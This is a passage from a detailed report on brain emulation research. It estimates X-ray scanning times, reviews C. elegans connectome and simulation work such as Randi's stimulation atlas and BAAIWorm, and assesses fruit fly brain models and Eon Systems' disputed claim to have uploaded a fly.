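Aidukas and colleagues' rate of 14,000 elements a second gives a rough idea of how far X-ray scanning has to go. A cubic millimetre is 10⁹ cubic micrometres, and an element 38 nanometres wide has a volume of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ cubic micrometres. So:

10⁹ ÷ (5.5 × 10⁻⁵) = 1.8 × 10¹³ elements

1.8 × 10¹³ ÷ 14,000 = 1.3 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 41 years

The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The chip is one centimetre square, with wiring 4 micrometres deep, as in the 2019 scan. The last column assumes that the synchrotron's recent upgrade makes scanning 100 times faster.

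| Sample | Resolution (nanometres) | Time at the 2024 rate | Time if 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, 1 square centimetre | 18.9 | 134 years | 16 months |
| Chip, 1 square centimetre | 4 | 14,000 years | 140 years |
| Cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 38 | 41 years | 5 months |
| Cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 20 | 280 years | 2.8 years |

The estimates for cortex could be wrong in either direction. Tissue has less contrast than a chip, which slows the scan, but a coarser image needs less exposure per element, which speeds it up. *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) reports scanning a cube 20 micrometres wide in under three hours at a British synchrotron. A cubic millimetre holds 125,000 such cubes and would take up to 43 years at that pace. The close match with 41 years is partly luck, because the two scans may have had different resolutions.

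The hundredfold speed-up is still a projection. The upgrade plan, *SLS-2*, gave an estimate of about 40 times more coherent X-rays, and the Paul Scherrer Institute now says up to 100. X-rays first reached the rebuilt instrument in July 2025. In a conference abstract, Holler (2026) describes new optics and a fast shutter designed to handle the extra power. FocalPlane's *Imaging spotlight revealing mouse brain ultrastructure using non-destructive X-ray tomography* (2026) sets a target of less than a week for a useful volume of tissue. With the full speed-up, a week of scanning at 38 nanometres would cover a cube about 0.36 millimetres wide, useful for studying local circuits but far smaller than a mouse's brain.

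Researchers who scan chips have been more ambitious. In an article reposted by StatNano (2022), they expected to be able to scan entire chips within hours after improvements over the next few years. Even after the upgrade, the chip in the table would take 16 months to scan at 18.9 nanometres. Scanning it in ten hours would require a further thousandfold speed-up or much coarser images.

### How far the analogy goes

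The analogy between chips and brains holds best for tracing. In both cases, researchers turn images into a list of connections. They also took the X-ray method from chips to brain tissue, using the same instruments and much of the same software.

Engineers also copied the 6502 without a theory of the whole chip, but they needed to know how its components worked. A cubic millimetre of brain contains about 100,000 neurons and 700 million synapses, or about 7,000 synapses per neuron, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute. Jonas and Kording write that the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a similar variety of proteins at each synapse. Nobody has a rule for how these parts behave that is as short and reliable as the one for a transistor.

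Better X-ray images won't provide the rule for inferring function from structure. Ptychography measures electron density, which in stained tissue mostly shows where the heavy metals have settled, so it reveals as little about receptors and ion channels as electron microscopy does. Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring function as an unsolved problem and see more promise in expansion microscopy, which can label molecules as well as show shapes.

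Brains also store memory differently from the Atari. The console's games came on cartridges, and the Visual6502 team could load a game's program as a digital file, so they only had to copy the processor, which is the same in every console and doesn't change as it runs. In a brain, much of what the animal has learned lies in the strengths of its synapses, so a copy with the right wiring but the wrong strengths could lose both the memories and the behaviour.

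Checking a copy is also harder for a brain. A processor with a serious error usually fails to start a game, but a brain model with the wrong weights may still produce rhythms and firing patterns that look realistic, as the chip's own "brain waves" did. But brains probably tolerate small errors better. More than half of the 6502's traced transistors could each stop at least one game by failing, whereas people lose neurons throughout life without obvious effect. The experts missed roughly a third of the synapses in the X-ray images. Missing that share of a chip's connections would be disastrous, but nobody yet knows how much it would matter in a brain.

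## New measurements and models of the worm, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2023, biologists made many of the measurements that earlier modellers of *C. elegans* had lacked. They mapped more animals, filmed about half the neurons in freely crawling worms, and switched on neurons one at a time to see which others responded. In 2024 a team combined such data in a simulated worm that steers towards food. But the measurements showed that worm neurons also affect one another through chemicals that bypass the synapses, and the simulated worms omit these signals.

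### Better maps

*Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes* (Cook, Jarrell and colleagues, 2019) maps the connections of the hermaphrodite, which has 302 neurons, and of the male, which has 385. The hermaphrodite map is based on prints from the 1986 project, and the map of the male's head is based on new electron microscope images.

Cook and colleagues found several mistakes in the 1986 map. In two places the original tracing had switched the fibres of two neurons. Three types of cell listed as interneurons, which connect neurons to one another, were really motor neurons, which drive muscles, and three supposed motor neurons were really interneurons. A modeller who relied on the old map could therefore have sent commands to the muscles through the wrong cells. Cook and colleagues also estimated the strength of each connection from the number of consecutive sections its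 synapses spanned. This is probably a better estimate than the number of synapses alone, but the new map still didn't show whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

*Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2021) mapped the brains of eight genetically identical hermaphrodites, from newly hatched larvae to two adults. The number of synapses rose from about 1,300 at birth to about 8,000 in the adults. The layout hardly changed, because fibres that touched at birth stayed in contact and most new synapses formed where fibres already touched.

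The wiring differed more between individuals than many biologists had assumed. About 43 percent of the connections between cells were missing in at least one animal. These variable connections were mostly weak. They averaged 1.4 synapses in adults, compared with 6.6 for connections that stayed stable from birth, so they made up only 16 percent of the synapses. Connections from motor neurons to muscles varied least.

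Only two of the eight worms were adults, so most comparisons were between worms of different ages. Witvliet and colleagues tried to separate individual variation from the effects of age by counting a connection as variable only if it showed no consistent trend with age. If their figure is about right, a map of one worm is a good guide to the strong connections in another but a poor guide to the weak ones. Nobody knows how much the weak connections affect behaviour.

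### Filming the brain of a crawling worm

Biologists now tell the neurons of a moving worm apart using NeuroPAL, a strain in which combinations of coloured labels identify almost every neuron.

In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023), Atanas, Kim and colleagues recorded neurons throughout the head in freely moving worms. They filmed about 60 animals for about 16 minutes each and followed around 150 neurons at 1.7 images a second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They then built a statistical model of how each neuron's activity related to the worm's movements, and matched the neurons to cells in the connectome. Some neurons changed what they encoded when the animal's internal state changed, so a model that gives each neuron one fixed role will sometimes be wrong.

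These data were much better than what OpenWorm's founders had, but they covered only about half the nervous system and, at 1.7 images a second, missed any rapid change. Individual neurons can be recorded faster. Tokunaga and colleagues (2024) recorded voltage directly at 20 to 250 images a second in several hundred worms, but for no more than a minute each.

### Switching on one neuron at a time

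In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one Dalrymple had planned for Nemaload a decade earlier. They bred worms whose neurons all carried a light-sensitive protein, a calcium indicator and the NeuroPAL labels. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at one neuron for up to half a second while a microscope filmed the rest of the head. They did this for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms.

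They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, about 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Randi and colleagues call such a pair functionally connected, whether the signal travelled directly or through other cells. The true share is probably higher, because many pairs responded in some trials but not in others. In some pairs, even the sign of the response varied.

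To compare these results with the wiring, Randi and colleagues built a model of the network. They took the strengths of the connections from the connectome, estimated the signs from the genes each neuron uses, and made standard assumptions about timing. Then they stimulated each model neuron and recorded the predicted responses. Pairs of neurons with a strong predicted response tended to respond more strongly in real worms, but the overall match was poor. Its R² was below zero, which means the model did worse than predicting the average response for every pair.

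To test whether the model had failed only because its weights were wrong, the usual explanation for the failure of earlier worm models, Randi and colleagues searched for the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measured responses. They did not add any connection missing from the map. The match improved but remained poor.

### Signals outside the synapses

One reason for the mismatch is that neuropeptides and some other signalling chemicals bypass the synapses. Randi and colleagues tested this with 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein that neurons need to release these chemicals. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better than those of normal worms did. Fifty-three pairs of neurons had a functional connection in normal worms but not in the mutants.

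The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. The model predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on three types of sensory neuron, yet all three responded strongly. In the mutants, their responses shrank or disappeared. Some of these responses began within a second, although biologists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow signals that adjust how excitable a neuron is.

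Neuropeptides can also reverse the sign of a connection. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY through its main transmitter, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide. A modeller who inferred the sign from the main transmitter alone would wrongly make the connection inhibitory.

These signals explain only part of the mismatch, since the wiring predicted the mutants' responses poorly too. The model's neurons may be too simple or its timing may be wrong, and the recordings are noisy. Randi and colleagues also had to immobilise the worms, which were abnormally slow even when free to move, crawling at about 0.02 millimetres a second compared with 0.15 for normal worms. But the RID result doesn't depend on the model's assumptions, because RID has hardly any wiring that could carry the signal.

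Randi and colleagues found that a simulation built from the measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than one built from the connectome. This is good evidence for Dalrymple's view that researchers need to stimulate neurons as well as map them. It is also discouraging for anyone hoping to infer a brain's activity from its structure alone, though perhaps less so for large brains. Randi and colleagues point out that drifting chemicals may work unusually well in an animal as small as a worm.

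### BAAIWorm, step by step

The most detailed simulated worm is BAAIWorm, which a team led by Lei Ma at the National Biomedical Imaging Center in Beijing published in December 2024. The team reused OpenWorm's cell shapes and body but added feedback from the environment, which OpenWorm's model lacked. They built it in four steps:

1. They modelled 136 neurons as multicompartment neurons with 14 types of ion channel. They checked five of these models against electrode recordings from real cells, and set the parameters of the others according to the functional group each belonged to.
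2. They connected the neurons according to the connectome. A program then adjusted the strengths and other properties of the connections until the neurons' activity resembled calcium recordings.
3. They built a body from 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles, and placed it in a simulated fluid.
4. They closed the loop. The concentration of food around the worm affects its sensory neurons, the network drives the muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration that the worm senses next.

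The simulated worm zigzags towards food, as real worms do. When the team removed synapses, gap junctions or the neurons' fibres, the whole network's activity changed and the worm moved forward less well.

| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Measured, from electron microscope images |
| Shapes of the neurons | Measured, by way of OpenWorm |
| Electrical behaviour of single neurons | Checked against recordings for five neurons, inferred for 131 |
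| Strengths of the connections | Fitted to recorded activity |
| Body and muscles | Based on anatomy, with a symmetrical arrangement of muscles |
| Forces from the fluid | Simplified, so that the model runs in real time |
| Senses | Simplified |
| Neuropeptides | Left out |

*Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* (2024), a page from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes BAAIWorm as covering the worm's entire 302-neuron nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 neurons in the model, or 45 percent, and list the full network as future work. The page also quotes Padraig Gleeson of University College London, who has worked on OpenWorm's models. He praises BAAIWorm for bringing existing knowledge of the worm together in one coherent model, which seems a fair description.

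The network's resemblance to a real worm's is harder to judge. For each pair of neurons, the team compared how strongly their activity was correlated in the model and in the recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 (the square root) on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the team had tuned the connections to reproduce recorded activity, this figure mainly measures how well the tuning worked. A better test would be to stimulate each model neuron and compare the responses with those Randi measured.

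BAAIWorm's zigzag, like the Hiroshima worm's retreat, is only limited evidence that the network's connections are right. In 2026 researchers connected a simulated worm connectome to a simulated fly body, and after reinforcement learning the fly walked realistically. BAAIWorm is much closer to biology, but it could also move realistically with the wrong connections.

BAAIWorm also cannot learn, because its connections stay fixed after fitting. It doesn't represent any particular worm either, since its wiring, electrode recordings and calcium recordings come from different animals.

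### Other models from 2025 and 2026

The program modWorm covers the worm's complete connectome, according to the thesis *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*. It divides the worm into seven replaceable modules, including the neurons, the muscles and the sense of posture. The simulated worm crawls forwards or backwards when the modeller stimulates the appropriate neurons or pushes on the body. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) uses the modular approach to look for pathways from the senses to movement.

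Modellers can also test their models against Randi's measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers only a core group of neurons that control crawling. Stimulating the model neurons one at a time, as in the real experiment, produces a map that can be compared with Randi's. Without any stimulation, the neurons for forward movement settle at a higher level of activity than those for reversing, so the simulated network favours crawling forwards.

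A third approach leaves out the connections between neurons. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that predicts a worm's movement from its neural activity, and its neural activity from the shape of its body. The model treats each neuron as independent of the others once the worm's behaviour is known, so it can be trained on experiments that each record only some of the neurons. It could be useful for controlling a worm in the laboratory, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation because it does not model how one neuron drives another.

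*Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) instead models the interactions between neurons as changing from moment to moment. This fits the finding by Atanas and colleagues that neurons change their roles. A single table of weights, however accurate, might therefore not be enough to describe a worm.

### How much data would a purely statistical model need?

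Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks with almost no biology built in to predict worm brain activity, much as engineers train language models to predict text. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Simeon's team pooled several laboratories' calcium recordings of 284 worms, some crawling, some immobilised and some asleep. The networks trained on the first half of each recording and had to predict the second half.

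The best networks could predict about 20 to 30 steps ahead, at roughly 0.7 seconds a step. Calcium signals change slowly, which makes them easier to predict. One type of network improved especially quickly with more data, with its error falling by a factor of 1.57 each time the data doubled.

From this trend, it is possible to estimate how much data it would take to predict 180 steps, or about two minutes, instead of 20. That is nine times as far, so suppose that the error has to fall by a factor of nine. The number of doublings, k, is then:

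1.57ᵏ = 9, so k = ln 9 ÷ ln 1.57 = 4.87

Doubling the data 4.87 times multiplies it by about 29, so 284 worms would become a little over 8,200. The published estimate is about 8,400, with the multiple rounded to 30.

Recording that many worms for 16 minutes each would take about 2,240 hours, or 280 eight-hour days on one microscope, plus the time to prepare the animals. A well-funded laboratory could do it. The estimate assumes that a prediction nine times as long needs an error nine times smaller. This is its weak point, because each predicted step is the starting point for the next and small errors may compound. The table shows how much this assumption matters.

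| How the error grows | Required cut in error | Worms needed |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of steps | 9 times | About 8,300 |
| By 2 percent at each step | 24 times | About 37,000 |
| By 5 percent at each step | 2,500 times | About 46 million |

The error may also stop falling long before then. The networks get no data about what the worm is sensing, and the recordings leave out many of its neurons. If a worm reverses because it has smelled something unpleasant, a network given only the worm's past neural activity can't predict the reversal, however many other worms it has trained on. Noise in the recordings also limits how far the error can fall.

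Even if the extrapolation is right, the resulting network would be only a simulation. It could still help emulation researchers, for example by showing how much of the activity can be predicted.

### A plan to measure every neuron

In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed a more direct way to get the missing data. They want to reverse engineer the worm's whole nervous system by working out each neuron's input-output function, the rule that gives its response to any combination of signals from other cells. Experimenters would systematically stimulate neurons and record how the others responded. Modellers could then, in principle, use these rules to simulate everything the worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the project would take thousands of hours of experiments, but that its proposers have not published specific numbers or a funding plan.

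A rough calculation shows why it would take so long. By Witvliet's figures, a cell in an adult worm's brain receives connections from about nine others on average. If each of these is either on or off, there are 2⁹, or 512, combinations. At Randi's pace of one stimulation every 30 seconds, trying them all once would take a little over four hours for one neuron and about 1,280 hours for 300. Experimenters could save time by watching many neurons during each stimulation, but they would have to repeat most of the tests because a neuron's response varies, and test more combinations because real signals come in more than two strengths.

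Randi and colleagues recorded each worm for at most 40 minutes, so 1,280 hours would take more than 1,900 worms. Even finding the rule for a single neuron would require combining data from several worms, whose weak connections differ. The count of nine also leaves out neuropeptides. Biologists have now identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs in the worm, which shows where these signals could act but not when they do.

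The plan is still much more realistic than Nemaload was, because experimenters have already shown they can identify, stimulate and film the neurons. But it lacks an organisation to carry it out. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that no focused research organisation (a team set up to tackle one large technical project) was dedicated to the worm. They suggest founding a *C. elegans* emulation institute and mapping 100 worms to measure how much individuals vary. Larson, OpenWorm's co-founder, had called for something similar in 2021.

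### Where the worm stands

The worm is the only animal for which researchers have mapped the whole nervous system in several individuals, recorded about half of its neurons at once while it moved freely, and tested most of the connections in its head by direct stimulation. The table compares BAAIWorm with Zanichelli and colleagues' standard for a minimal brain emulation.

| Dimension | Minimal brain emulation | BAAIWorm |
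|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Measured wiring, with fitted strengths |
| Neurons covered | About all neurons in the brain | 136 of the worm's 302 neurons |
| Cell types | Diversity of cell types | Sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons |
| Model neuron | At least point neurons | Multicompartment neurons |
| Plasticity | No requirement stated | None |
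| Neuromodulation | No requirement stated | No neuropeptides |
| Timing | The timescale of spikes | Fast enough to follow ion channels |

BAAIWorm clearly falls short only on the number of neurons. Simpler models such as modWorm include every neuron but model each one in less detail. On the separate scale for behaviour, BAAIWorm reproduces one kind of movement in response to one kind of signal, whereas a real worm also sleeps, lays eggs and learns. Like the earlier models, it would fail Kaufman's test with trained worms.

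If Ma's team added the other 166 neurons, BAAIWorm could meet the minimum standard without including any of the neuropeptide signals Randi measured. Whether it would then behave like a worm depends on how much those signals matter in an animal moving freely outside the laboratory.

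## Models built on the fruit fly's wiring diagram, 2018 to 2026

The brain of the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, has more than 400 times as many neurons as *C. elegans*, yet modellers have had more success predicting what those neurons do from their wiring. In 2024 a very simple model of almost the whole brain got most of its testable predictions about taste and grooming right. In March 2026 Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and claimed to have uploaded a fly, and in September hobbyists connected a newer map to video games. The 2024 results hold up well, but in Eon's fly and most of the games the wiring controls much less of the behaviour than a viewer would guess.

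### From pieces of a brain to a whole nervous system

The first maps covered only parts of the fly's brain. Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory in Virginia, mapped seven of the repeating columns in the fly's visual system and then the inputs to its motion-detecting neurons. In 2018 a Janelia team published electron microscope images of an entire female brain. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, built a network of spiking neurons from the connection data then available. In 2020 another team mapped about 25,000 neurons in the middle of a different female brain. Nern, Lösche and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, catalogued the cells that process what a fly sees.

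FlyWire, a project led from Princeton University, traced the neurons in the 2018 images. In 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the result, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. The map contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026).

The next map, MaleCNS, covers a male's brain and nerve cord and has 166,700 neurons. Its makers include Janelia, Google Research and the Cambridge laboratory where Brenner's group mapped the worm. According to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026), they released the data in June 2026, and *Cell* published their paper on 3 September. They compared the map with a female's and found 262 cell types that occur in only one sex and 114 that occur in both but are wired differently, according to Infobae's *Google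 creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026).

Proofreading has not become noticeably faster. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) puts the work on FlyWire at 33 person-years, and Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* gives 44 for MaleCNS. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron for FlyWire and 32 for MaleCNS, though the two figures may not count the same kind of work.

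MaleCNS has a fifth more neurons than FlyWire and roughly twice as many synapses per neuron, for a total of about 124 million synapses. Most of the difference in synapses per neuron probably comes from how the two projects detect and count them. Modellers use synapse counts as weights, so a model tuned on one map will need retuning on the other.

The most useful addition in MaleCNS is the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. The cord contains the motor neurons for the fly's legs and wings, and more than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals to it from the brain. FlyWire stops at the neck, so it shows which cells drive a descending neuron but not how that neuron affects the legs. Anyone who wants a FlyWire model to walk has to invent that link. With MaleCNS, a modeller can follow the connections from the eye to the motor neurons, although the map doesn't include the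 muscles or synapse strengths.

### A brain model with one fitted number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an early version of FlyWire into a running model of 127,400 neurons. All of them are identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that rest at −52 millivolts, fire at −45 and have a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Only the connections differ:

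weight = number of synapses × sign × 0.275 millivolts

The signs come from software that predicts a synapse's transmitter from its appearance in the electron microscope images. The early worm modellers didn't have such software. If more than half of a neuron's synapses seem to release GABA or glutamate, the neuron inhibits all its partners. Otherwise it excites them. Neurons that release dopamine or serotonin count as excitatory, which is a crude approximation.

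Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that the motor neuron MN9 fires at roughly 80 percent of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second. They took the other values from earlier work on flies.

In this model a spike doesn't move the receiving neuron's voltage directly. It adds the weight w to a drive that fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows the drive more slowly. For a neuron at rest, the voltage t milliseconds after the drive arrives has risen by:

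(w/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The rise in voltage peaks at 0.157w after about 9 milliseconds, where w is 0.275 millivolts per synapse. A neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so a single spike can trigger it only through a connection of at least 7 ÷ (0.157 × 0.275), or 162, synapses. Fewer are needed when spikes repeat, because their effects add up. If the sending neuron fires 100 times a second, the average drive is 0.275 × 100 × 0.005, or 0.1375, millivolts per synapse, and about 51 synapses are enough.

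No neuron in the model fires until somebody stimulates the model. When Shiu's team made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 10 times a second, 45 neurons responded. At 200 times a second, 455 responded, which is less than half a percent of the brain's neurons.

### Testing the predictions on live flies

Feeding was a good first test because FlyWire contains the whole path, even though it lacks the nerve cord. The taste neurons send their fibres into the brain, which also contains MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube).

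Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make the proboscis extend. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond and that eight of them can activate MN9. It was less accurate at predicting which cells are needed for feeding. Silencing a cell type in the model cut MN9's firing by more than 20 percent for only three of five types that flies need in order to respond to sugar.

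The model also surprised biologists by predicting that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e, which seemed to attract flies to low concentrations of salt, would inhibit MN9. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9 less than the bitter-sensing neurons did, which could block even a strong sugar signal. Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate each class in live flies. Both classes made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but only the bitter-sensing neurons stopped them responding to a strong one, as the model had predicted.

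To study grooming, Shiu and colleagues stimulated the antennae's touch-sensitive neurons in the model. Two groups of these connect to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the grooming neuron, although the wiring diagram suggests that both would. Calcium imaging in real flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, but the team had not yet tested that explanation in a fly.

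Some of the model's failures probably reflect what it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but has no effect on MN9 in the model. Phantom is inhibitory and probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which is normally active in the fly but already silent in the model. Another cell type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in flies but not in the model. When the team blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea, flies behaved as if the cell were silent. So Usnea probably uses the kind of chemical signal that Randi found in the worm, which the model does not include.

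### What the accuracy figures measure

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 percent agreed with experiments. Futurism reported that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That figure probably comes from one large experiment in which the team activated 106 cell types in live flies. The model correctly predicted whether activating a cell type would move the proboscis in 101 cases, or 95 percent. It was right about 10 of the 11 types it predicted would cause movement and 91 of the 95 it predicted would not.

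But only 14 of the 106 cell types moved the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87 percent. The model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm, which is better evidence than its percentage score. Without this experiment, its overall accuracy falls to 84 percent, still very good for a model with one fitted parameter.

These percentages measure how often the model was right about particular neurons in two well-studied circuits, not how closely a simulated fly would behave like a real one. Shiu and colleagues say the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The model also includes 91 percent of the brain's neurons, but the match between the two 91 percent figures is a coincidence.

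The fly results are better than the worm results partly because the fly test was easier. Randi's team asked how strongly each neuron responds to every other neuron across most of the worm's head, whereas Shiu's team mostly asked yes-or-no questions about fast reflexes. The fly model might do much worse on Randi's test.

The predictions remain mostly accurate when the weights are moderately wrong. When the team raised or lowered the fitted constant by 30 percent and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy was 88 and 85 percent, respectively. The predictions are more sensitive to whether each connection excites or inhibits. Glutamate can do either in flies, and when the team made it excitatory in the model, the bitter-sensing neurons no longer suppressed feeding.

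### Training the values that the map leaves out

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues kept the wiring fixed and used deep learning to find the missing values. They combined two of Janelia's partial maps, worked out the typical connections of a column in the visual system, and repeated the pattern across 721 columns. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Its neurons don't spike, which is also true of many of the real ones.

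All neurons of a type have the same resting voltage and time constant, and all connections from one type to another have the same strength per synapse. This leaves only 734 numbers to find. The team showed the network film clips and used backpropagation to adjust these numbers until a small second network could work out how each part of the picture was moving from the model neurons' activity. The second network received the activity at only one instant, so the fly network had to make the comparisons over time that motion detection requires.

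Lappalainen's team trained its model without recordings of neurons, whereas BAAIWorm's makers had tuned their connections to recorded activity. Lappalainen's team could therefore use published recordings as a test. It trained 50 versions and compared the ten that did the task best with 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the versions correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known. They also picked out T4 and T5, two well-known families of motion-detecting neurons.

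Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the right wiring but random values predicted preferences for light or dark well but preferences for direction poorly. Trained models that specified only which cell types connect, without the pattern of connections between individual cells, also predicted activity poorly.

The wiring and the task together did not determine how the trained models worked internally. In real flies, a neuron called T4c responds to upward motion. In some of the models it responded to downward motion, and the average error of these models on the task was 5.316, compared with 5.297 for models with the correct direction. A network can therefore have a fly's wiring and do a fly's job almost equally well by a different internal process. This is a small-scale example of the difference between simulation and emulation. Measuring the direction T4c prefers was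 enough to tell the models apart. When the team kept only the models in which T4c preferred upward motion, two of the neurons that feed into it also responded as they do in real flies.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained a copy of each network, giving it the wiring but not the connection strengths, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the network had 10 percent of its possible connections and 0.38 when it had 80 percent. Brains have a small fraction of their possible connections, which favours the method. Its main limitation is that the modeller must be able to state what the circuit does and score how well the model does it. That is easy for motion detection, but nobody knows how to do it for most of the brain.

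### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to groom, walks on and feeds. He called the simulation the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. Futurism quotes him as writing that it is "not an animation" but "a copy of a biological brain". Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, said the company had uploaded a fly.

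Eon Systems then explained how the fly works in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a post far more careful than the publicity. In it, the company says plainly that the system combines existing models. The brain is Shiu's, the visual system is Lappalainen's, and the body is NeuroMechFly v2, which EPFL researchers built to simulate a fly's movements and senses. The body has 87 joints and runs in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

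The program repeats the same loop every 15 milliseconds:

1. It converts events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons.
2. It runs the brain model.
3. It reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands, such as "turn left" or "go faster".
4. Ready-made controllers turn the commands into joint movements, which change what the fly senses next.

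Most of the skill in the fourth step comes from the controllers, not the brain model. For walking, Eon slightly modified existing NeuroMechFly controllers that had learned to imitate real flies, so the walk would look lifelike whatever sent the commands. Wissner-Gross wrote that the video does not show "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology". That may be literally true, since the controllers were trained by imitation learning, but it is misleading about what moves the legs.

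| What the fly does | What the brain model contributes | What has to be added |
|---|---|---|
| Walks | Activity of the neuron oDN1, which sets the speed | A controller that moves the legs |
| Turns | Activity of the neurons DNa01 and DNa02 | A hand-chosen rule that converts firing into turning, and the same controller |
| Grooms | The path from touch neurons in the antennae to descending neurons | Virtual dust, and a controller for the movement |
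| Feeds | The path from taste neurons to MN9 | The movement of the proboscis |
| Sees | Very little, since Eon calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative" | Lappalainen's model, which supplies the activity |

The connectome contributes most to feeding and grooming, the two circuits that Shiu had already tested without a body. It probably contributes less to the approach to food. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a programmer who tried to rebuild the system says he hoped that activating the sugar neurons would make the fly walk towards food, but it didn't. This is consistent with real flies, in which sugar-sensing neurons are known to suppress walking. His rebuild may differ from Eon's system, though, so it can't show what drives Eon's fly forward.

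Neuroscientists objected strongly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that Eon's explanation made some of them angrier, and that some accused the company of gross misrepresentation. They also asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord. According to Eon's post, trained controllers stand in for the nerve cord.

According to AIChief, two critics raised more specific objections in comments to The Verge. Bates, a neuroscientist, wanted Eon to compare the fly's behaviour with real data using clear measures, and pointed out that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the company was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because transmitters and connection strengths were missing. Bates's objection is stronger. Nayebi's is partly unfair, since Shiu's model includes predicted transmitters and uses synapse counts as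 connection strengths, but he is right that nobody has measured the strengths.

Kenneth Hayworth, who had followed the worm projects, was a private adviser to Eon. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him saying he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. Both men's ties to Eon gave them a reason to be kind to it, so their criticism carries more weight. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, also argued in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* that the field needs agreed definitions and tests for upload claims.

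Andregg stood by the claim when a reporter asked him about it again in an article carried by TechYes. He called the fly a minimum viable product and conceded that it "isn't a perfect replica". He also said that he and his collaborators think it is conscious in a limited sense, but Eon's post gives no evidence for this.

Eon published its account in a blog post that contains no measurements comparing the simulated fly with real ones. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that the company had released code for the brain model but not for the new part, the connection to the body. Without that code, outsiders can't check how much the hand-chosen rules contribute. Eon's next target is a mouse, but the company says in its post that the fly does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover an animal's full range of behaviour.

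### Flies that play video games

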